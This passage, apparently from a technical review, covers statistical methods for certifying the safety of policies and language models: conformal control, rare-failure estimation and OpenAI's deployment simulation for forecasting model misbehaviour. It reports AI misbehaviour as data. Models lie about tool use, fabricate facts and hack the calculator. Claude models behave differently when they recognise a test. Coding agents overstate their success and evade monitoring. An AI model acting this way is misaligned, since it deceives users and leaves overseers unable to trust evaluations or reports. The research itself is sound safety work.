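Stopping at the first failure matters because the rate of harm does not always have to rise as β increases. An algorithm that checked every value and took the largest one that passed could pick a value that passed only by luck. Earlier conformal methods avoided this by assuming that the loss changes in only one direction as the tuning parameter increases.

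To run the compromise, software draws actions from the new policy until it accepts one, accepting each with probability min(1, βπ₀/π). This method, called *rejection sampling*, does not require calculating ψ. With β = 2 in the example, the software always accepts A, accepts B 45% of the time and accepts C 4% of the time, so it needs 3.3 draws per decision on average. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy with a matching acceptance rule is more efficient. Changing the tolerance requires a new cap but no retraining.

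### What conformal policy control guarantees

If losses lie between 0 and B and the safe policy's own average loss is at most α, the theorem of Prinster and colleagues states that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

The number ε measures how sensitive the cap is to the data. It is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. With α = 6%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound on the rate of harm is 6.94%. The theorem does not give the value of ε for a particular application.

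The average on the left is over both the calibration data and future cases. If many hospitals each collect their own calibration data and set their own cap, the bound applies to the average rate of harm across all the hospitals. Half could have a rate of 2% and half 10%, for an average of 6%. With a split at δ = 0.05, no more than 5% of hospitals would release a policy above the limit. But the split can only accept or reject a policy, whereas conformal policy control can turn a policy that would fail the test into a usable one.

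The guarantee also requires the distribution of contexts to stay the same. This assumption suits a system whose outputs do not affect its later inputs, but an insulin dose changes the patient's next state. Treating a whole insulin episode as one action would avoid this problem in theory, but rejection sampling would then have to draw an entire episode and perhaps discard it, which is impossible once the patient has received the doses. Rejection sampling is better suited to generating molecules or text, because a program can discard any number of drafts.

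The exact weights require too much computation once several earlier policies have contributed data. In their experiments, Prinster and colleagues treat those policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

They report three main experiments. In the first, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions from a set of about 4,850, and a filter removed claims in which the model had low confidence. The filter was meant to keep the share of false claims among those that remained below a limit. For 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, the share stayed at or below the limit on average, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods did. This experiment tested the underlying statistical method by adjusting a filter threshold, not by capping a policy.

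The other two did use a cap. In one, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and health spending. An artificial rule made some records off limits. With a tolerance of 20%, the share of off-limits choices stayed at about the target while predictions improved. In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic version of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for valid sequences. The cap kept this share near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model spent fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

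A tolerance of 20% or 60% makes sense when a violation wastes one trial. These experiments provide little evidence about how the method would perform with a tolerance of 1% and patients at risk.

### A guarantee for whole trajectories

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) deals with the case where actions do change what happens next. In its main example, a planner predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a car outside a safety radius around the predicted path. Observed runs show how large the radius must be to contain the pedestrian's whole actual path 90% of the time. But if the car then drives differently, the pedestrian may react, and the measured radius may no longer contain the path 90% of the time.

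The solution is to enlarge the radius in proportion to the change in policy:

new radius = measured radius + sensitivity × size of the policy change

The sensitivity is a limit on how much the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. A smaller radius lets the car change its route more, but a larger change in route requires a larger radius, so the planner has to find a radius that satisfies both conditions. In a second test, with small drones, the initial radius was 8 metres and the measured radius was 1.31 metres. The method at first cut the radius only to 3.82 metres, then collected new runs and reached about 1 metre by the fifth update.

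The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration data, a run has at least a 90% probability of staying safe from start to finish. This is more informative than a single average, but it requires more assumptions. The system must respond smoothly, someone must know an upper limit on its sensitivity, and the starting radius must be safe. The sensitivity limit generally grows with the length of the run. For example, a small difference that grows by 5% per step is about 11 times as large after 50 steps.

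The method also requires new runs after every update. At these confidence levels, 150 runs are barely enough to compute a radius. The tests used 1,000 runs per update for the car and 200 for the drones. The method can therefore be used to move safely from one policy to the next, but not to certify a very different policy from old logs alone.

In the car test, the enlarged radius contained the pedestrian's path at least as often as intended. When a planner remeasured the radius at each update but ignored its own change of policy, the radius almost never contained the path in the first few updates. The drone test was less informative because no method caused a collision, as the other drones had learned to avoid collisions by themselves.

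### Small changes are the easiest to certify

Under all these methods, a policy passes more easily if it stays close to the logging policy. In the earlier 10-decision example, the logging policy takes action B a tenth of the time. Suppose a cautious new policy takes it a fifth of the time and truly improves the average return by 0.02, while a bold one takes it half the time and improves the return by 0.10. If the test uses 80,000 of the 100,000 logged trajectories, they are equivalent to about 28,000 on-policy trajectories for the cautious policy but only about 3 for the bold one. With a standard deviation of 0.3 in returns, the approximate 95% margins are 0.003 and 0.29. The cautious policy therefore passes easily, while the bold one will probably fail even though its improvement is five times as large.

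Confining the learner has a similar effect. SPIBB keeps the baseline wherever records are scarce, which may include the rare and severe cases where a better treatment would matter most. In conformal policy control, the imaginary record gets more weight the further the policy departs from the baseline. Even with no harm in any calibration record, a 1% tolerance requires 495 records when the largest weight is 5, and 4,950 when it is 50.

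A developer can improve a policy more by making several small updates and collecting data after each one. On mountain car, Thomas and colleagues found that a single update from 200 trajectories gave an average return of about 0.6 with their approximate bounds, while repeated updates using the same total number of trajectories reached between 0.7 and 0.86. But each update puts a new policy into use, and the test that approves it can be wrong. Over ten updates at δ = 0.05, the chance of approving at least one bad policy can reach 50% unless the developer divides δ among the updates, which widens the margin at each one.

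## Does a guarantee about the average cover rare catastrophic failures?

In the first section's dosing example, the new policy had a better average return but made severe hypoglycaemia more common. The same can happen when disasters are much rarer. Suppose an episode that ends in disaster has a return of 0. Under current practice, 1 episode in 100,000 ends in disaster and the rest have a return of 0.80. Under a new policy, 1 in 200 ends in disaster and the rest have a return of 0.81. The new policy has the better average, 0.80595 compared with 0.79999. But over 13,652 episodes, the size of the insulin dataset, it would cause about 68 disasters, while current practice would probably cause none.

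A guarantee about the average limits the rate of disasters only very loosely. When returns lie between 0 and 1, a disaster with probability p can lower the average by at most p, so a gain of 0.01 in ordinary episodes outweighs almost any disaster rate below 1%. If ordinary episodes can return as much as 1, an average of 0.80 is compatible with a disaster rate of 20%.

A developer could penalise disasters more heavily. A disaster that occurs once in 100,000 episodes would have to score about −1,000 to cancel a gain of 0.01. But Hoeffding's margin grows with the range of possible returns. With 13,652 on-policy episodes, the margin is about 0.01 when returns lie between 0 and 1, and about 10 when they lie between −1,000 and 1, which is far too wide to show a gain of 0.01.

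### Bounding the whole distribution of returns

An analyst can instead bound how often each level of return occurs. In 2021, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to do this from logs. They estimate F(ν), the probability that the new policy's return is at most ν, by

F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × 1{Rᵢ ≤ ν}

Here wᵢ is the importance weight of trajectory i, and the last factor is 1 if the trajectory's return is at most ν and 0 otherwise. The estimator is ordinary importance sampling with this factor in place of the return, so with full coverage it is unbiased for every ν.

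To turn the estimate into a guarantee, the analyst picks several return levels, computes a confidence interval for F at each, and divides δ among the intervals. F cannot fall as ν rises, so an upper limit on F at 0.5 is also an upper limit at 0.3. The intervals therefore form a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

The band gives bounds on any summary of the distribution. The 5% *quantile* is the return that the worst 5% of episodes do not exceed. The 5% *tail average* (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) is the average return of those episodes. For either one, the lowest value among all curves inside the band is a lower bound. All these bounds hold at once because they come from the same band.

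Chandak and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of simulated task, including insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. Their bounds on the average were about as tight as the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues, which covers only the average. Bounds on the tail average and the variance needed more data than bounds on the median. The test conditions were favourable because the logging policies followed the new policy at least half the time and otherwise chose at random, which kept the ratio at any one decision to at most 2.

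The confidence band can't give a useful bound on the extreme tail because it has a minimum width. Even with 13,652 on-policy episodes, a standard 95% band extends 1.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The band therefore always allows a 1.2% probability of the worst possible return, so the lower bound on the 1% quantile is no better than that return. The bound on the average return of the worst 5% of episodes is calculated as if nearly a quarter of them had the worst possible return.

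Reweighting makes this worse. For example, if one logged disaster among 100,000 trajectories has a weight of 1,000, it raises the estimated disaster rate by a percentage point. Chandak and colleagues can also allow for a change of population after release by widening the band by ε, but even an ε of 0.1 percentage points rules out any claim that disasters are rarer than 1 in 1,000.

### The rule of three

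An analyst who cares about a single kind of disaster can do better than a band by counting on-policy runs. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983, to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful answers in the test.

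| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

Thirty million runs is about 2,200 times the number of episodes in the insulin dataset. The same limit applies to OpenAI's deployment simulation, which the next section describes.

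The runs must also be independent and resemble real use. Testing a hundred rewordings of each of 30 requests gives 3,000 runs. If the rewordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean answers multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same answers multiply those odds by only 1.3. A test of this size therefore gives good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

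### A clean log from another policy

A log with no failures shows that the *logging* policy rarely fails. To draw a conclusion about the new policy, suppose that no trajectory can have an importance weight above W. Every failing trajectory is then at most W times as likely under the new policy as under the logging policy, so the new policy's failure rate is at most W times the logging policy's. With no failures in n logged trajectories, the 95% upper bound is

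3W/n

If W is 5, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million takes 150 million clean trajectories. In the earlier example with 10 decisions, the new policy takes action B half the time and the logging policy takes it a tenth of the time. W is then 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, and the analyst needs about 290 trillion clean trajectories. No method can avoid this requirement without further assumptions, because the failure might occur only after ten B's in a row.

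If the new policy takes an action that the logging policy never takes, W is infinite and the formula gives no bound. The log may contain no catastrophic failures because clinicians recognised a dangerous dose and avoided it. The analyst can support a claim of 1 in 10 million only if trajectories with unlogged actions are rarer than that under the new policy, or if there is other evidence that those actions are safe.

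### Estimates and forecasts from test runs

Language models are easier to test than dosing policies because a model can answer test prompts without anyone acting on the answers. Testers can therefore collect on-policy data safely, and the main obstacle is the number of runs required. Several recent methods aim to measure rare failures with fewer runs, but they support two different kinds of claim.

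Testers can get an unbiased estimate of a rare failure rate, with a confidence bound, by deliberately producing more failures than normal use would and correcting for this using known probabilities. As they add runs, the estimate approaches the true rate. Testers can also forecast the rate by measuring failures where they are common and extending a fitted curve to where they are rare. More runs determine the curve more precisely, but if the true relation departs from the curve where failures are rare, the forecast approaches the wrong rate.

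### Sampling inputs that cause failures

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models fail on a known set of inputs. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or 1 failure in 100,000.) The researchers wrote arithmetic word problems as templates with blanks for names and numbers, gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each, and took a majority vote over several answers in each run. The failures clustered heavily. In one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

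Their *cross-entropy method* begins by drawing all values equally often. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. Testers then correct for this by weighting each input by its probability under the uniform distribution divided by its probability under the new one (its importance weight). Some draws still come from the uniform distribution. If 10% do, every input remains at least a tenth as likely as before, so no weight exceeds 10.

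For one model and template, this gave an interval of the same width with 156 times fewer runs. For the other pairs, the reduction ranged from none to 17-fold. On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%, differences that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss.

When a model never failed, the search had no failures to guide it. After a million runs without a failure, Kim and colleagues reported a 99% interval for the failure rate of 0 to 0.00053%. The upper limit comes from the same calculation as the rule of three, with ln(200) ≈ 5.3 in place of 3 because the interval is two-sided and has higher confidence. The measured failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 3%, so in these tests only plain counting supported a claim of 99.999% reliability.

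The method reduces the number of runs needed only if failures cluster and the early rounds find the clusters. Suppose the early rounds miss an input that has probability 1 in 100,000 under the uniform distribution and always causes a failure. With 100,000 final draws, a tenth of them uniform, there is a 90% chance that this input never appears. If it appears once, it adds ten times its true share to the estimate. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is usually too low, and the interval does not reflect the error. Kim and colleagues checked their intervals against a reference rate from a billion resampled draws, which a tester investigating a new failure would not have.

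### Copying partial responses that look risky

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Weighted ensemble sampling*, which physicists developed for molecular simulations, estimates how often those answers are harmful. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

Suppose a tester starts 1,000 responses, each with weight 0.001, and pauses them after a few words. Ten of them, with a total weight of 0.01, look as if they may turn harmful. The algorithm copies these ten at random until there are 500, each with weight 0.01/500 = 0.00002. It also draws 500 at random from the other 990, allowing repeats, and gives each a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The original model then continues all 1,000, and the algorithm repeats this at later pauses. If five of the risky copies end up harmful and nothing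 else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.01%. With 1,000 ordinary responses, the lowest estimate above zero would be 0.1%.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the algorithm groups the responses, because copying and discarding leave the expected weight of each partial response unchanged. Good grouping reduces the variance. Liu and colleagues group responses by the model's internal activations at first, and later by a harm classifier's score.

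They tested this on a small story-writing model. About a million direct samples contained 13 toxic stories, a reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000. The version whose average came closest to that rate gave 1.25 per 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The match is partly luck, since the standard error was about 0.33 for the average and about 0.34 for the reference rate.

Single runs varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.07 per 100,000. The variance was about half that of direct sampling, so the method reduced the number of runs needed by about half, not by 99%. However, it returned zero in only 6% of runs, while direct sampling with the same budget would return zero in about 84%. Grouping by the classifier's score alone was less efficient than direct sampling.

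Liu and colleagues also point out that testers can reuse the samples if the definition of harm changes. When they lowered the classifier's threshold so that more stories counted as toxic, the estimates from their activation-based versions stayed within about 2% of the reference, but two methods that had learned to steer the model towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low.

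The efficiency gain depends on risky responses looking different before they become harmful. If a harmful sentence usually follows an ordinary beginning, the algorithm cannot identify that beginning as one to copy. The confidence intervals are also approximate because the theory behind them requires many responses.

### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

Safety training often makes a failure too rare to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reverses the effect of the training until the failure is common, measures its rate there and extrapolates back to the trained model. The main example is a model that learned to write programs that compare secret codes in a fixed amount of time. It fails if it writes a plain comparison, whose running time can reveal part of the secret.

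The method needs the token probabilities of the model before training, p_before, and after it, p_after. It combines them with a setting α:

ln p_α = ln p_before + α (ln p_before − ln p_after) − a normalising term

At α = −1 this is the trained model, and at α = 0 it is the untrained one. Larger values exaggerate the difference between them. To choose α, the algorithm generates responses at many values and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the untrained model's. This requires no labels. It then looks for the highest α at which the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise linearly. In the example this was α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

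A line needs a slope as well as a point. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing responses y. Differentiating the sum and dividing by P(α) gives

d ln P / dα = average of d ln p_α(y) / dα over the failing responses

The token probabilities determine the right side, so the same 124 failures are used to estimate both the point and the slope. The forecast is very sensitive to the slope. If the slope were 1.7, for example, going from α = 4.5 to α = −1 would lower the rate from 12.1% to about 1 in 95,000. A 10% steeper slope would divide that forecast by 2.5.

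Reichherzer and colleagues compared their forecasts with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Of these forecasts, 37 were within a factor of three. They also computed an importance sampling estimate from each amplified batch, which doesn't rely on a straight line. The table shows five of the twelve combinations where the model had to write a whole function.

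| Failure rate by direct count | Share of these failures whose program also appeared in the amplified batch | Forecast ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |

Importance sampling was more accurate when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the trained model. When it made different mistakes, the estimate could be 75 times too low, and its 95% interval also lay far below the direct count. An unbiased estimate is therefore not enough for a safety claim, because its interval can be wrong if the sample contains none of the failures that matter.

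The forecast avoided the largest errors, but it was too low by a factor of eight in the third row, where failures were rarest. Its interval missed the direct count because it allowed for sampling error but not for a bend in the line. Without a direct count, a developer could not have distinguished this case from the first two.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

The probability of failure also varies across prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each test prompt leads to a harmful response, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, fit a line to the ten highest scores, and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

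For example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has p = 0.06%, a score of about −2, and the fitted line rises by 1.15 for every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast score for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is then about 0.3, or p = 48%. Even if nothing went wrong in the test, the forecast would be that this prompt causes harm about half the time.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the settings in that experiment, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. They drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution.

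Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two conditions for the forecast to be accurate. The line must stay nearly straight as far as the forecast extends, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If 1 prompt in 100 million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of that kind, and the line will then describe only the other prompts. A deployment of 10 billion prompts will contain about 100 of the dangerous kind.

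They found such errors with real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They propose training the model until its highest scores lie close to a line. On these prompts, a small amount of training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that training on a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, so testers should also check the model with measures not used in training.

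### Searching can prove danger but not safety

A search for failures can also give a lower bound on their probability that holds with certainty. A language model assigns a probability to every token, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of any response. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a search towards harmful responses to a prompt and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful response, as judged by the classifier they use. It can be above zero even when ordinary sampling finds no failures and can give only a lower bound of zero.

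The search gives a lower bound on the probability of harm, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. If a search has examined responses with a total probability of 30% and found harmful ones with a total probability of 1 in a million, any share of the remaining 70% could still be harmful. To get an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues return to counting harmful responses in random samples.

None of these methods has been tested on failure rates as low as 1 in 10 million. The rarest failures that Reichherzer and colleagues and Liu and colleagues checked against direct counts had rates between 1 and a few in 100,000, which is at least 100 times higher. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and at that volume a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would mean 250 failures a day.

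## What can production logs predict about an unreleased language model?

A failure rate measured on test prompts holds after release only if users send similar prompts. A company that already runs a chatbot has a large record of real prompts, but an older model wrote the recorded replies. The older model is the logging policy, the unreleased model is the new policy, and each reply is an action.

### Why reweighting whole replies fails

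A language model writes a reply as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), so the importance weight of a logged reply is the product of one ratio per token. If two models are so alike that each ratio has a second moment of only 1.05, the second moment of the weight for a 500-token reply is 1.05^500, or about 39 billion. A log of a million replies would then be far less informative than one reply from the new model. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), Liu, Xiong and colleagues measured weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude for language models that act as agents.

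The developer doesn't need these importance weights, because the new model can generate its own replies to the logged messages without sending them to users. Many harms are visible in the text of a reply, so a grader can judge the reply without knowing how the user would have reacted.

*Deployment simulation* works this way. The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*). The new model X then writes the next reply. If Y is the old model, the simulated rate of some behaviour is

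r(X → Y) = average, over prefixes from Y's deployment, of the probability that X's reply shows the behaviour

The developer wants to know r(X), the same average over prefixes from X's own deployment. X writes the final reply in both cases, so only the shift in the prefixes remains. It remains because Y wrote the earlier replies in the logs and users responded to them. This is Kakade and Langford's "measure mismatch" again, with the new policy's actions averaged over the old policy's states.

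Suppose that 1,000 conversations open with a borderline request. The old model complies with 5% of these requests and the new model with 50%. Users who get a refusal leave. The others ask a follow-up question, and the new model gives a disallowed answer to half of these questions. The log contains only 50 follow-up questions, so the simulation would produce about 25 disallowed answers. After release, users would ask 500 follow-up questions and get about 250 disallowed answers. The log doesn't undercount opening messages in this way, although a new model may still attract different users or encourage different requests.

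### Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The sample left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data.

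The study tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. A grader based on GPT-5 labelled the simulated replies and, after release, the real ones, so a behaviour that it always fails to detect would be absent from both the forecast and the data used to check it.

The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release. After the release, they improved their software and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table shows some of these later forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

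| Behaviour | Measured, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Measured, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 is in the last row, where the forecast for *calculator hacking* was 21 times too low. In this behavior, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content, 8 were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

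Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

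Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better than the assumption that the previous model's rates would hold in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). Its better forecast for lies about tools almost exactly offset its worse forecast for fabricated facts.

The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. Among categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate than the previous rates in 8 of 11 cases for GPT-5.4, and across the three releases it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The other baseline was OpenAI's set of "challenging prompts", production prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. On the large changes that both methods could predict, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13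 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts. For smaller changes in the same categories, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases, about what chance would give, and a developer does not know before release which changes will be large.

The simulation's advantage over challenging prompts in predicting rates is also less well supported than it first looked. The forecasts registered before release showed no significant advantage (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts did (p = 0.006), but Williams and colleagues then found an error that had weakened the baseline. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

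Simulated conversations can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and was found in retrospect.

### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own, Williams and colleagues could replay it on its own prefixes as well as on GPT-5.2's. This splits the error of each forecast into two factors:

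r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

The first factor on the right compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of using the old model's traffic. The second compares a simulation with real use of the same model, so it measures how realistic the test environment is. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

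The worst errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from that used in production, a mismatch they have since corrected.

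The change in state distribution, a serious problem in the medical examples, was therefore a fairly small one here. But the 2.5-fold limit describes one change between two similar models in a chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about a model with new abilities or tools. A developer also cannot calculate the first factor before release, because it requires the new model's own traffic. The developer can more easily check the environment in advance, by replaying the *current* model on its own prefixes and comparing the result with its known rates.

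Users' habits also change while a model stays the same. The typical variation in a behaviour's rate within one deployment was larger than the typical change between successive models, though updates to the system's instructions may explain some of the variation within a deployment. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period and concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

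### Models that recognise a test

These predictions assume that a model replies to a replayed prefix as it would to a real user. But a model's reply depends on everything in its input, including any sign that the situation is a test. If there is such a sign, the tester measures the model's behaviour with that sign present instead of its behaviour with real users. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

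A model can behave very differently when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an artificial task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). Someone who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would underestimate how often it cheats without the line by a factor of about five. This result is tentative and comes from a single task, but a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a related experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to suspicion that content was fake, the model mentioned being tested less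 often and misbehaved more.

A developer can't correct for this by assuming that models always behave better in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

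Developers do not always publish how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's report gave little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

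Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test because real users wrote the prompts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reply in three settings and measured its test awareness in three ways. The 5.1% figure comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

| Measure | Real production | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
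| A separate GPT-5.2 judges the conversation to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions oversight | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of production | 0.84–76% |
| The model's reasoning says that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of production | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A newer model has to continue an older model's conversations, and the unfamiliar style of the earlier replies might reveal that it is being tested. The GPT-5.4 forecasts showed little sign of this. GPT-5.4 wrote that it was being evaluated in 2.7 of 100,000 replies when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use. These figures count only what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they would miss cases where it recognised a test without mentioning it.

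### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the files will have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool calls, and read from network services without changing anything. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none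 of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the third model could not tell the two apart.

A simulation that looks real to a judge can still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, but when Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates were also close to those in real use. That comparison tests the simulated environment but not the effect of using an older model's prefixes, since the same model produced both sets of sessions. The original tool results are also less useful when a new model takes a different path through a task, so the simulator has the least useful information where the new model differs most from the old one.

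### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually have no access to production logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The predicted rates of behaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent production data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

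*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. The errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that mostly involve tools or longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Newer public data may help with these categories. For example, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

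Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which a grader may need to tell a lie from a mistake. In Sheahan and Carroll's tests, hiding the reasoning raised the average error across the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

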